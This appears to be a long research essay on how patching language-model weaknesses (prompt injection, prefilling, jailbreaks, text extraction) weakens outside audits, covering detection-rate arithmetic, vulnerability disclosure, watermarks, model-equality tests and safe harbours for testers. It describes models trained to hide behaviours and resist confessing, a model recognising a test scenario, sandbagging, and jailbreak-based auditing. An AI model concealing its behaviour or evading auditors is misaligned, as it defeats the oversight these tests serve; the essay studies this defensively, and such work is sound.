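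The measure does not cover the feature that customers lost, which Anthropic calls partial-turn prefilling, and the card gives no separate score for it. Anthropic describes it as more powerful than full-turn prefilling and says that, for Opus 4.6 and all newer models, it "is not generally available to external users". Outsiders therefore cannot run the stronger test on Sonnet 5 or find the model's results in the card.

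Anthropic has a reasonable case for treating the two groups differently. If customers cannot prefill replies, a model's vulnerability to prefilling is less dangerous in the product. The company still needs to know about the vulnerability, because someone might steal the weights or find another way to produce the same effect. But outsiders then have to trust the company's choice of tests and its summary of the results.

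Customers can also get summaries of Fable 5's reasoning but never the full text, whereas the Sonnet 5 card quotes that model's reasoning directly. In one scenario, the investigator had prefilled turns in which the model acted as a rogue AI. Sonnet 5 reasoned that "this is obviously a scenario designed to test whether I" would continue to comply. An outside auditor who saw the model behave well but could not see its reasoning might not realise that it had recognised the test.

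### Exceptions for researchers

Anthropic makes some exceptions. When it retired Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, it invited researchers in its release notes to apply for continued access through its External Researcher Access Program. This could let someone repeat an old experiment, such as the one in which Marks and colleagues prefilled an Opus 4 thought about a secret goal, but it does not restore prefilling on current models.

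Passing a security check does not restore the other features either. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, for example for cybersecurity work, but the model's check on edited conversations applies to every account.

OpenAI agreed to let Carlini and colleagues attack its models, and it confirmed that their measurements were right. In return, the researchers deleted the data and did not publish the size of the model behind ChatGPT.

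## What a patch does to an audit tool

When Anthropic stopped customers from prefilling replies, anyone who tried got an error message. A conference that hides instructions in papers gets no notice when chatbots stop following them, so it can run the same test and catch fewer people. The table compares how patches affect, or could affect, the tests in the nine cases.

| Case | Weakness used | Fact tested | Who tests whom | What the patch changes | What remains of the test |
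|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in papers | Prompt injection | Did a model help write this review? | Conference tests reviewers | Models ignore hidden text or warn the user about it | A match is still strong evidence, but the test catches fewer reviews |
| Adversarial prompts | Response to optimised text | Does this service run my model or a descendant? | Owner tests suspected copier | Filters block some prompts, and training might change the answers | Most prompts pass the filters tried so far |
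| Owners' backdoors | Planted backdoor | Is this model a copy of mine? | Owner tests suspected copier | Cleaning the model can erase the mark | A match is still evidence, but its absence means little |
| Training text | Extraction attack | Did the developer train on this text? | Rights holder tests developer | Filters block the output | The weights still hold the text, and a court can order access |
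| System prompts | Extraction attack | What did the company tell its chatbot? | Users and journalists test company | Filters block text that resembles the prompt | Paraphrases, which the company can deny |
| Planted secrets | Prefilling, user persona sampling, memorised triggers | Can this method find what a model hides? | Researchers test their own models | Training makes the model resist confessing | Some tools still work, depending on how the model learned its secret |
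| Censored models | Prefilling, dropping the chat format | Does the model know facts that it denies? | Researchers test a developer's model | Training or a closed interface blocks the method | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Concealed abilities | Jailbreaks, fine-tuning | What can the model do? | Developers and auditors test a model | Safeguards resist tampering | The developer can test an unprotected version, while outsiders get a minimum estimate |
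| Withdrawn features | Output scores, prefilling, edited conversations | How large is the model, and how does it behave under altered conditions? | Outsiders test provider | Customers lose the feature | The developer can still run the full test |

### Four outcomes

A patch can visibly stop a test from working, weaken it without any sign, leave it usable only by the developer, or create a new trace that auditors can look for. One patch can do several of these.

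A patch does the least damage to an auditor's conclusions when it makes the tool fail visibly. If a prefilled request returns an error, the auditor knows that the test did not run and can record the question as open.

Silent weakening is more dangerous because the auditor still gets a result. It threatens every test that relies on how a model responds to unusual text. For example, Hu and colleagues warn that future training methods may make models less vulnerable to prompt injection, which could make their fingerprints less distinctive or durable.

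Changes other than security patches can also weaken an audit tool. One of the two Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues tested had learned to reason before every answer. It kept reasoning even when the researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, which made prefilling particularly ineffective. Its developer presumably trained it this way to improve its answers, without considering auditors.

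After some patches, only the developer can still run a test. Anthropic still prefills its own models' replies, and a developer can measure a model's abilities before adding a safeguard that outsiders would have to break. In these cases, evidence is still available, but it comes from the developer being audited.

A patch can also leave a trace. Gemini's filter against reciting copyrighted text sometimes returned a notice about recitation, which suggested that the model had begun to reproduce a book. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test by an industry and academic consortium, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then disguised by various jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests,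 which may be a similar trace of patching.

One explanation is that these models had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Maple and colleagues also mention genuine robustness, failure to understand the disguised requests, and errors by the AI judges. An auditor could test the first explanation by putting harmless questions in the same disguises. If a model answers "What is the capital of Peru?" when asked plainly but refuses it inside a jailbreak, it is reacting to the form, and the auditor can't infer from its refusals under that jailbreak what it would otherwise do.

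### What silence means

The danger of silent weakening is easiest to see in numbers. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model hides something. Let *d* be the test's detection rate and *f* its false-positive rate. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model hides something is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, 100 of which hide something, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test flags 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. Of the 911 models that pass, 20 hide something, so a model that passes has about a 2% chance of hiding something, down from 10% before the test.

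Now suppose a patch cuts the detection rate to 10%. The test then passes 981 models, of which 90 (about 9%) hide something. This makes a pass almost worthless, although it looks the same as before.

| Detection rate | Chance that a model hides something if the test finds nothing | Chance that it does if the test flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2% | 90% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 69% |
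| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |

The last column assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 1%. Each flag is also less likely to be correct, because there are fewer true findings alongside the nine false ones. ICML's test is largely unaffected because its false-positive rate is so low.

An auditor who does not know about the patch would report a risk of 2% when the real figure is 9%. An auditor who suspects a patch and thinks detection rates of 80% and 10% are equally likely should estimate the risk at about 6%.

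Running the weakened test again may not help, because whatever made it miss the secret once will probably make it miss again. Even if ten different tests each had a 10% detection rate and failed independently, a 4% risk would remain after all of them found nothing. Together they would also flag nearly 10% of the harmless models.

### Remeasuring after an update

After a patch, the auditor has to measure the tool's detection rate again, because the patch may have changed how the model responds to the tool. This measurement has to use models whose secrets the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, already knows, because nobody knows whether the model under audit hides anything.

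AuditBench gives an idea of how large the change can be. Its auditing agent succeeded more than twice as often on the easiest group of models as on the hardest. The two groups differed in both how they learned their behaviours and how they learned not to confess them, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared two kinds of training against confessing in models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The milder kind used examples of replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger kind also penalised replies that gave the secret away. With the milder training, white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 percentage points. The best tool, text completion with automatically generated inputs, fell only slightly, from 86.6% to 82.6%.

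A single change in training therefore made one set of tools hinder auditors instead of helping them, but barely affected another set. An auditor would have had trouble predicting which tools would get worse. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend validating tools on models trained in many ways, because a benchmark built around one kind of training can create false confidence.

Ten models with independent secrets are enough to reveal a fall in the detection rate as steep as the one in the example. If the tool still has an 80% detection rate, it will find fewer than five of the ten secrets less than 1% of the time. If the rate has dropped to 10%, it will find five or more only about 0.2% of the time. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take hundreds of models. The auditor also needs models without secrets to check whether the update has raised the false-positive rate.

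Getting the right models is harder. Cywiński et al. and Sheshadri et al. released theirs publicly, so anyone can try a new tool on them, but those models do not contain the patch that a company added to its service last week. To measure a tool against that patch, someone has to plant secrets in the updated model, and for a closed model that is usually the developer. The developer would then be helping to calibrate a test of its own honesty, and could choose secrets that are easy to find.

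### Reporting a weakness or keeping it

An auditor who discovers a weakness has to decide whether to tell the developer. Reporting it protects users, but the developer's patch will probably end the test, perhaps before the auditor has examined the other models it would work on. If the auditor keeps the weakness secret, the test still works, but users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it, and the auditor's results are hard to believe because nobody else can repeat them.

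The harm from keeping a weakness secret depends on what the weakness allows. One that only makes a censored model describe the Tiananmen protests accurately does little harm to ordinary users while it remains unpatched. One that makes an email assistant obey a stranger's hidden text puts its users' private messages at risk. A universal jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, and probably no audit finding would justify keeping one secret for long.

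The standard compromise in computer security is for the person who finds a software flaw to report it privately and delay publication for a few months while the vendor fixes it (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted such reports, coordinated fixes among the affected vendors and published advisories afterwards. The researchers who extracted training text from ChatGPT took a similar approach, waiting 90 days before publishing.

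Someone who reports an ordinary software flaw usually wants it fixed, so they lose only time. An auditor who reports a model's weakness also loses a way to test the model once the developer patches it. The auditor can reduce the loss by finishing the planned tests and saving dated outputs before reporting, but cannot use the same weakness to check next year's model.

#### Governments that keep flaws

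Governments sometimes keep a software flaw secret so they can use it. The US government has long used "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, for spying and other cyber operations. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) reports that some were so dangerous that the National Security Agency's own hackers wanted to disclose them. Officials decide whether to disclose each flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its 2017 charter requires them to review any decision to withhold a flaw after one year (The Washington Times, 2017).

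The same article describes an online leak of Microsoft software flaws that the National Security Agency had kept secret. Attackers used them in the WannaCry attack, which crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. An auditor's private collection of jailbreaks could leak in the same way.

Outsiders also have little means of judging whether the process strikes the right balance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 flaws disclosed in fiscal year 2023, including ten reconsidered from earlier years. It does not include the number that vendors patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Under the law, as published on govinfo, the number of flaws submitted for review goes in a classified report, so the public cannot work out what share the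 government kept.

An auditor has a better motive for secrecy than a spy agency, since the auditor is trying to find out what a model or its maker conceals. But users are equally exposed either way, and an auditor working alone has nobody to overrule a bad decision. Auditors would do well to copy the practice of setting a fixed date to reconsider each weakness. Healey and Daniel argue that the government's process must change because AI will soon find a large number of flaws. If AI also makes weaknesses in models easier to find, auditors should expect the ones they keep private to become known sooner.

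#### Reporting flaws in AI models

Auditors who want to report a weakness may have trouble doing so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

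An auditor who uses a jailbreak to check a company's public statement, then submits it to a reward programme that requires a non-disclosure agreement, might lose both the test and the right to publish the results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction both require such an agreement. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies and publish once they have coordinated the timing.

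*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms asked for 7 to 53 pieces of information. The researchers consulted 49 experts and built a shared form that can send one report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases.

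Reporting a weakness to more companies protects more users, but it also ends more of the tests that rely on that weakness. If the same weakness works on five companies' models, a single submission could lead all five to patch it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want this to happen, and they propose an independent clearing house that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company at the same time and let the researcher publish after an embargo. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies and agencies subscribe to reports of the kinds of flaw that concern them, and argues for legal protection for researchers who follow good-faith rules.

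These proposals treat the weakness as the thing to report, but an auditor often also has to report what the weakness exposed, such as a concealed instruction to ignore criticism of the company's owner. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly enough to cover both, since their definition includes behaviour that violates a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The auditor could try to report only the instruction, but a developer will want to reproduce the finding, and the steps for reproducing it reveal the weakness.

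#### Publishing the method but not the questions

Maple and colleagues publish their method, the categories of attack and the overall results, but withhold the attack prompts and the code that generates them. They reserve the full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks. They restrict access partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to protect the test, because a developer can train a model on published prompts and improve its score without making it more robust.

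Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that this can work for fingerprints. The researchers tested whether a copier could evade LLMPrint by further training. A copier who had the exact prompts and word pairs could evade the test completely, but one who knew only the general method, and had to train against invented prompts and pairs, remained detectable in nearly every case. The owner can therefore publish the method and keep the prompts secret. If the prompts leak, building another 300 for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor.

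Withholding details protects a test much less when the test relies on a general habit of models, as with the hidden instructions that the NeurIPS committee declined to discuss. Keeping the wording secret can stop reviewers from searching for the phrases, but a developer can still train its model to ignore all instructions in documents without knowing the wording of any particular one.

### The case for an inherent conflict

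A conference that hides an instruction in a paper and a thief who hides one in an email both rely on the model obeying text its user did not write. A patch that removes this behavior makes the model safer for its users but also makes the conference's hidden instruction useless. Even a careful patch has this problem, because the developer has no reliable way to remove the behavior for thieves while keeping it for auditors.

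Several researchers acknowledge some form of this dependence. Hu and colleagues list their reliance on prompt injection as a limitation. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that making a model resistant to further training could also hide its abilities from auditors. In both cases, a successful defense would make auditing harder even if the defender had nothing to hide.

The conflict between patching a vulnerability and using it for audits is strongest for outsiders who can send only text. A developer that removes prefilling from its public interface can still use it in its own tests, and could give auditors the same access. Training a model to ignore hidden text, however, changes the weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model, whatever access they have.

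### The case against it

One objection is that an audit tool was never dependable if a dishonest party could always evade it, so a patch that breaks it does less damage than it seems to. Agarwal and colleagues concede that their hidden instructions were not difficult to get around, especially once people knew about them. Nasery, Contente and colleagues showed that a determined host could defeat most of the ownership fingerprints they tried.

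This objection is much stronger against a negative result than a positive one. ICML's organisers said their test might catch only the most careless cases, yet it identified 795 reviews with almost no risk of a false accusation. Many people are careless or don't know about the test, so a patch that protects them along with the careful destroys evidence. But an auditor who treated the absence of a match as proof of honesty was already wrong before any patch.

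A model that resists attack may have less for an auditor to find, because some patches remove what the auditor was looking for. Deleting duplicate training texts, for example, leaves less memorised text to extract, and successful unlearning would leave less dangerous knowledge. But a filter or a trained refusal only blocks access to material that is still in the model.

The objection is weakest for hidden behaviours, which a model shows without being attacked. A model that resists misuse by refusing every jailbreak could still quietly favour one country's interests in its policy advice. Sheshadri and colleagues built models with hidden behaviours, including this bias, and the models often confessed when asked directly. Training against confession made them admit their behaviours far less often on new prompts and prefilled openings, but it did not remove the behaviours, which all 56 models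 still showed more strongly than the original Llama model.

Those models had learned to resist confessing, which is different from resisting misuse in general, but other evidence points the same way. The 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors survived safety training. In Maple and colleagues' test, the three models that became safer under attack gave more unsafe answers when asked directly, so whatever protected them from jailbreaks had not made them harmless.

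A direct test would use two sets of models, one with planted behaviours and one without. Researchers would train half of each set to resist jailbreaks, then measure the behaviours in situations that trigger them, instead of asking the models to report them. If the behaviours faded along with the vulnerability, a developer could cite jailbreak resistance as some evidence that its model has fewer hidden behaviours. If they did not, a good score on a jailbreak benchmark would mainly mean that auditors' tools were likely to miss more.

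## Ways to audit a model without relying on its weaknesses

If developers keep repairing the weaknesses that auditors exploit, auditors will need other sources of evidence. The table compares the main candidates.

| Method | What it can establish | Who must cooperate | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the weights, training data and company records | What the model can do and how the company made it | The developer | Hand over a different model or incomplete records |
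| Testing a version with fewer safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | The developer | Refuse access to critics |
| Watermark in generated text | Whether one company's models helped write a text | The developer, which holds the key | Rewrite the text |
| Statistical comparison of two services | Whether both give the same range of answers | Nobody, if the auditor has a trusted reference | Run the right model only during the test |
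| Cryptographic proof or secure hardware | Which model produced an answer | The provider | Change a filter or prompt that the proof does not cover |

### Access to the model and its records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for white-box audits. An auditor who can only send prompts may find a fault, but cannot prove that there is none. Access to the weights also lets an auditor fine-tune the model, study its activations and use its gradients to search for failures. These methods still attack the model, but they do not depend on a vulnerability that the developer happened to leave in the public product.

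Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare many answers, but one with white-box access can test whether the model's activations reveal if the user is conservative or liberal. If they do not, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers. However, a capable model will probably register a political view that the user has just stated, even if the view doesn't affect its answers, so few models would pass this test.

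Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. With this access, auditors could directly settle some questions that outsiders have tried to answer with attacks, such as whether a company trained its model on a particular novel, or who told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk.

Fine-tuning access can also improve black-box tests. After a developer patches a model, an auditor needs versions with known secrets to measure how often a test still works. An auditor who can fine-tune the patched model can choose and plant those secrets without involving the developer.

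Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers, where they can study the weights without copying them. This is difficult because some results could allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites.

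Neither arrangement guarantees that the developer has supplied the right model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a thorough audit depends partly on the company's honesty. The paper recommends the first level for advanced models in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The first level matches the best current practice.

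### Versions for verified users

An evaluator measuring a model's capabilities would prefer a version that does not refuse, since a jailbreak may lower the model's score. Anthropic sells its most capable models in pairs. According to its release notes for 9 November 2026, Mythos 5.2 offers "the same capabilities" as Fable 5.2, but only to organisations Anthropic has verified. The two have the same price and the same input and output limits, which suggests that they differ mainly in their safeguards.

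An evaluator with access to both Mythos and Fable could ask them the same questions. Suppose Mythos answers 80% of a set of hacking questions correctly and Fable answers 15%. The evaluator could use the gap to estimate how much the public safeguards block. Mythos's score would also be a better guide than a jailbreak to what an attacker could gain by getting past those safeguards. The comparison would not expose sandbagging, because it could affect both versions.

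Anthropic decides who qualifies, so a critic might not get access. It also keeps data from both models for 30 days unless it expressly agrees otherwise. An evaluator who wants to reuse secret test questions therefore has to trust the company not to train on them or build a filter based on them.

Governments can negotiate their own access to models. China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government evaluate new models before release. The government could then find problems before the public is exposed to them, but people outside the government still depend on what it chooses to publish.

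### The auditors that six companies have promised to hire

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

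The commitment in Stan's list is only to hire an auditor. It leaves open whether the auditor will see the weights, a version without safeguards, the company's records or only the public product. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start before the companies have to put in place the standards an audit might check.

The companies will choose their own auditors, and presumably pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protections against this conflict of interest, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. It also argues that an audit's conclusions should expire when the model changes enough to undermine them. Otherwise, a company could keep citing an audit of a model it no longer runs.

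### Watermarks in text

A developer can make its models' text easier to identify by adding a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. When several next words would do equally well, the software normally chooses among them with a random number. With the watermark, it derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices are consistent with it.

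In a simplified example, a passage has 100 places where two words would be equally good, and the key selects one each time. A person writing alone would match the key about 50 times, and would match it 70 times or more in only about 1 in 25,000 passages. If edits disrupted half of Claude's choices, about 75 of the 100 would still match. With only ten such places, a person would match all ten in 1 in 1,024 passages, so short texts provide weak evidence. Code and factual statements also provide weak evidence because they leave the model fewer free choices.

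Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, and extended it to Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models. Changing the sampling settings may remove the watermark on six older models. Neither article gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate, so users of the detector cannot tell how reliable a result is.

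A conference could use the detector to look for machine-written reviews, and the test would still work if chatbots stopped obeying hidden instructions. But it would detect only text from Claude, because other companies use different keys or methods. The watermark also doesn't show whether Claude wrote a review or heavily edited it. For example, a review that a person wrote entirely in Chinese and had Claude translate would be fully watermarked.

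The watermark is less useful against someone who steals a model. An owner's backdoor is in the weights, but this watermark comes from the way the software picks words, so a thief could avoid it by running the weights with different software. The watermark might expose a service that secretly buys its answers from Anthropic, since it also appears in text generated through the API and cloud partners.

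Anthropic controls who can run this test. Its detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, independent researchers, educational organisations and some businesses. Someone in a dispute with Anthropic over a text would have to rely on the company's own detector.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Some checks need neither a weakness nor the provider's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same ordinary prompts to both many times. For each pair of replies to a prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

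distance = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average count for two replies from the trusted copy, *B* is the average for two replies from the service, and *C* is the average for one reply from each. If both run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If *A* is 12, *B* is 14 and *C* is 10, the distance is 6.

Chance alone will produce some distance between the two sets of replies. To find out how much, the auditor can repeatedly mix the two sets, split them at random into two new ones and recalculate the distance. Flagging a service only when its original distance exceeds 95% of the distances from these random splits keeps the false-positive rate at about 5%.

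At that rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. These trials compared tokens instead of characters, which makes differences easier to detect. The test was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. When comparing characters, it always detected a switch between models from different families, but detected a switch between some related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

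In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per test. They flagged 11. At the 1% false-positive rate they set, about 0.3 false alarms would be expected if all 31 services were honest. The outputs of one Perplexity service differed from those of the real Llama-3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

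A flag shows that the answers differ, but not why. The provider may have compressed the model to save money, set it up wrongly or replaced it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested for replacement among "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. The test used a fingerprint that matches answers to specific models. Of 24 model offerings from three resellers, 11 failed the check and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a medical exam, the model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37%, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

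Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but does not prove it, and that a service that passes once may switch models later. Repeating the test takes few resources, and an auditor can choose new prompts each time to make the test hard for the provider to recognise.

The need for a trusted reference is a more serious limit. Anyone can run Meta's published weights, but for a closed model the only reference is usually the developer's own service. The test can then detect a dishonest reseller, or a change since last month, but it cannot show that the developer is honest.

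During an official audit, the auditor could save answers from the version it examines, with the system prompt and filters in place. It could later use these as a reference to compare with answers from the public service. This might have caught Perplexity's mistake of testing one version of its retrained DeepSeek model and serving another.

### Proof of which model answered

A provider could go further and attach a cryptographic proof to every answer. It would first publish a sealed commitment to the audited weights, and each proof would then let anyone check that the answer came from those weights without seeing them. These proofs are extremely reliable but slow to generate. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters. A chat model can have thousands of times as many parameters and makes a new prediction for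 every token.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolation and can sign a record of what it loaded. Zhang and colleagues cite research that evaluates these environments as a way to verify which model a service runs. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its signing keys.

Both methods connect an answer to a particular set of weights but do not show whether those weights contain a backdoor or a hidden bias. The signed record also has to cover the system prompt and filters. Otherwise, a company could add an instruction to ignore its critics and still provide a valid proof.

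### Whether the law can replace voluntary cooperation

Most of these methods require help from the company under investigation. By contrast, novelists did not need Meta's permission to find out what Llama had memorised, nor did users need xAI's to find the instruction about Musk. A company with something to hide can refuse access, limit it or, as xAI's published prompts showed, leave something out. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires it. They note that Google told the EU in 2021 there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than access to its source code.

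A law can require companies to cooperate with audits and punish them for lying. Courts already order companies to hand over evidence in lawsuits, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under rules that protect both sides. Access required by law could reveal far more than any jailbreak, including emails that show what a company intended.

In the United States, however, the main arrangement for outside audits is still voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the White House announced the accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering making the framework binding. Requirements can also be revoked, as President Trump did in January 2025 with a 2023 executive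 order that made some developers share test results with the government.

The law also works best against companies that investigators can find. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow services, 15 of which belonged to people who did not clearly identify themselves. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing. If such a seller has copied a model, its owner will probably need a fingerprint before a court order can help.

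Even an identifiable company can cheat on a compulsory test, as Volkswagen did until researchers measured its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly argues that any AI audit should include at least black-box access, because this access provides evidence of how the system behaves in practice.

An independent check should therefore remain alongside official access. It could consist mostly of ordinary questions and equality tests, sent from accounts the company does not know belong to an auditor. A few attack-based tests would add evidence that ordinary questions cannot provide, such as the text of a hidden system prompt. If the results contradicted the official audit, the auditor could demand an explanation and look more closely. Because the audit would not depend on this check alone, the auditor could limit the attacks to weaknesses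 that pose little danger to users and would have no reason to keep a universal jailbreak secret.

### Protecting independent testers

People who run such checks risk losing their accounts or being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Llama 2's licence also ended a user's access if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, which could deter the kind of test a novelist might want to run.

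Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these testers' accounts, and to offer an appeal if it does. The researchers proposed that universities or other independent bodies approve testers, so that companies could not favour testers friendly to them. They also objected to policies at Meta and Anthropic that let the company alone decide who was acting in good faith.

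These promises would not protect a tester from criminal charges. They need not shield criminals, because they would cover only testers who could show afterwards that they had followed the rules.

Companies have adopted only parts of this plan. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities after reading an early draft. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer with comprehensive protection. In January, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research and to support researchers if others sue, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The same article notes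 that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing.

The standard may not cover every audit. Under HackerOne's wording, taking sensitive data may not count as good faith, which could worry someone trying to extract personal information from a model to prove the model contains it. The protection also binds only the company that adopts it, so a tester who reaches a model through another firm's product could still face a claim from that firm.

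Jailbreaks remain a particular problem. OpenAI (2026) opened a public reward programme for safety flaws in March. It accepts prompt injections that hijack an agent at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private campaigns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in August that safe harbours may not clearly apply to jailbreaks either.

A safe harbour can also shorten the useful life of the test it protects. Longpre and colleagues' version requires testers to report vulnerabilities promptly, and the developer can then fix the vulnerability that the test relies on. Lawmakers or companies could let testers wait longer before reporting a harmless quirk that helps an auditor identify a model.
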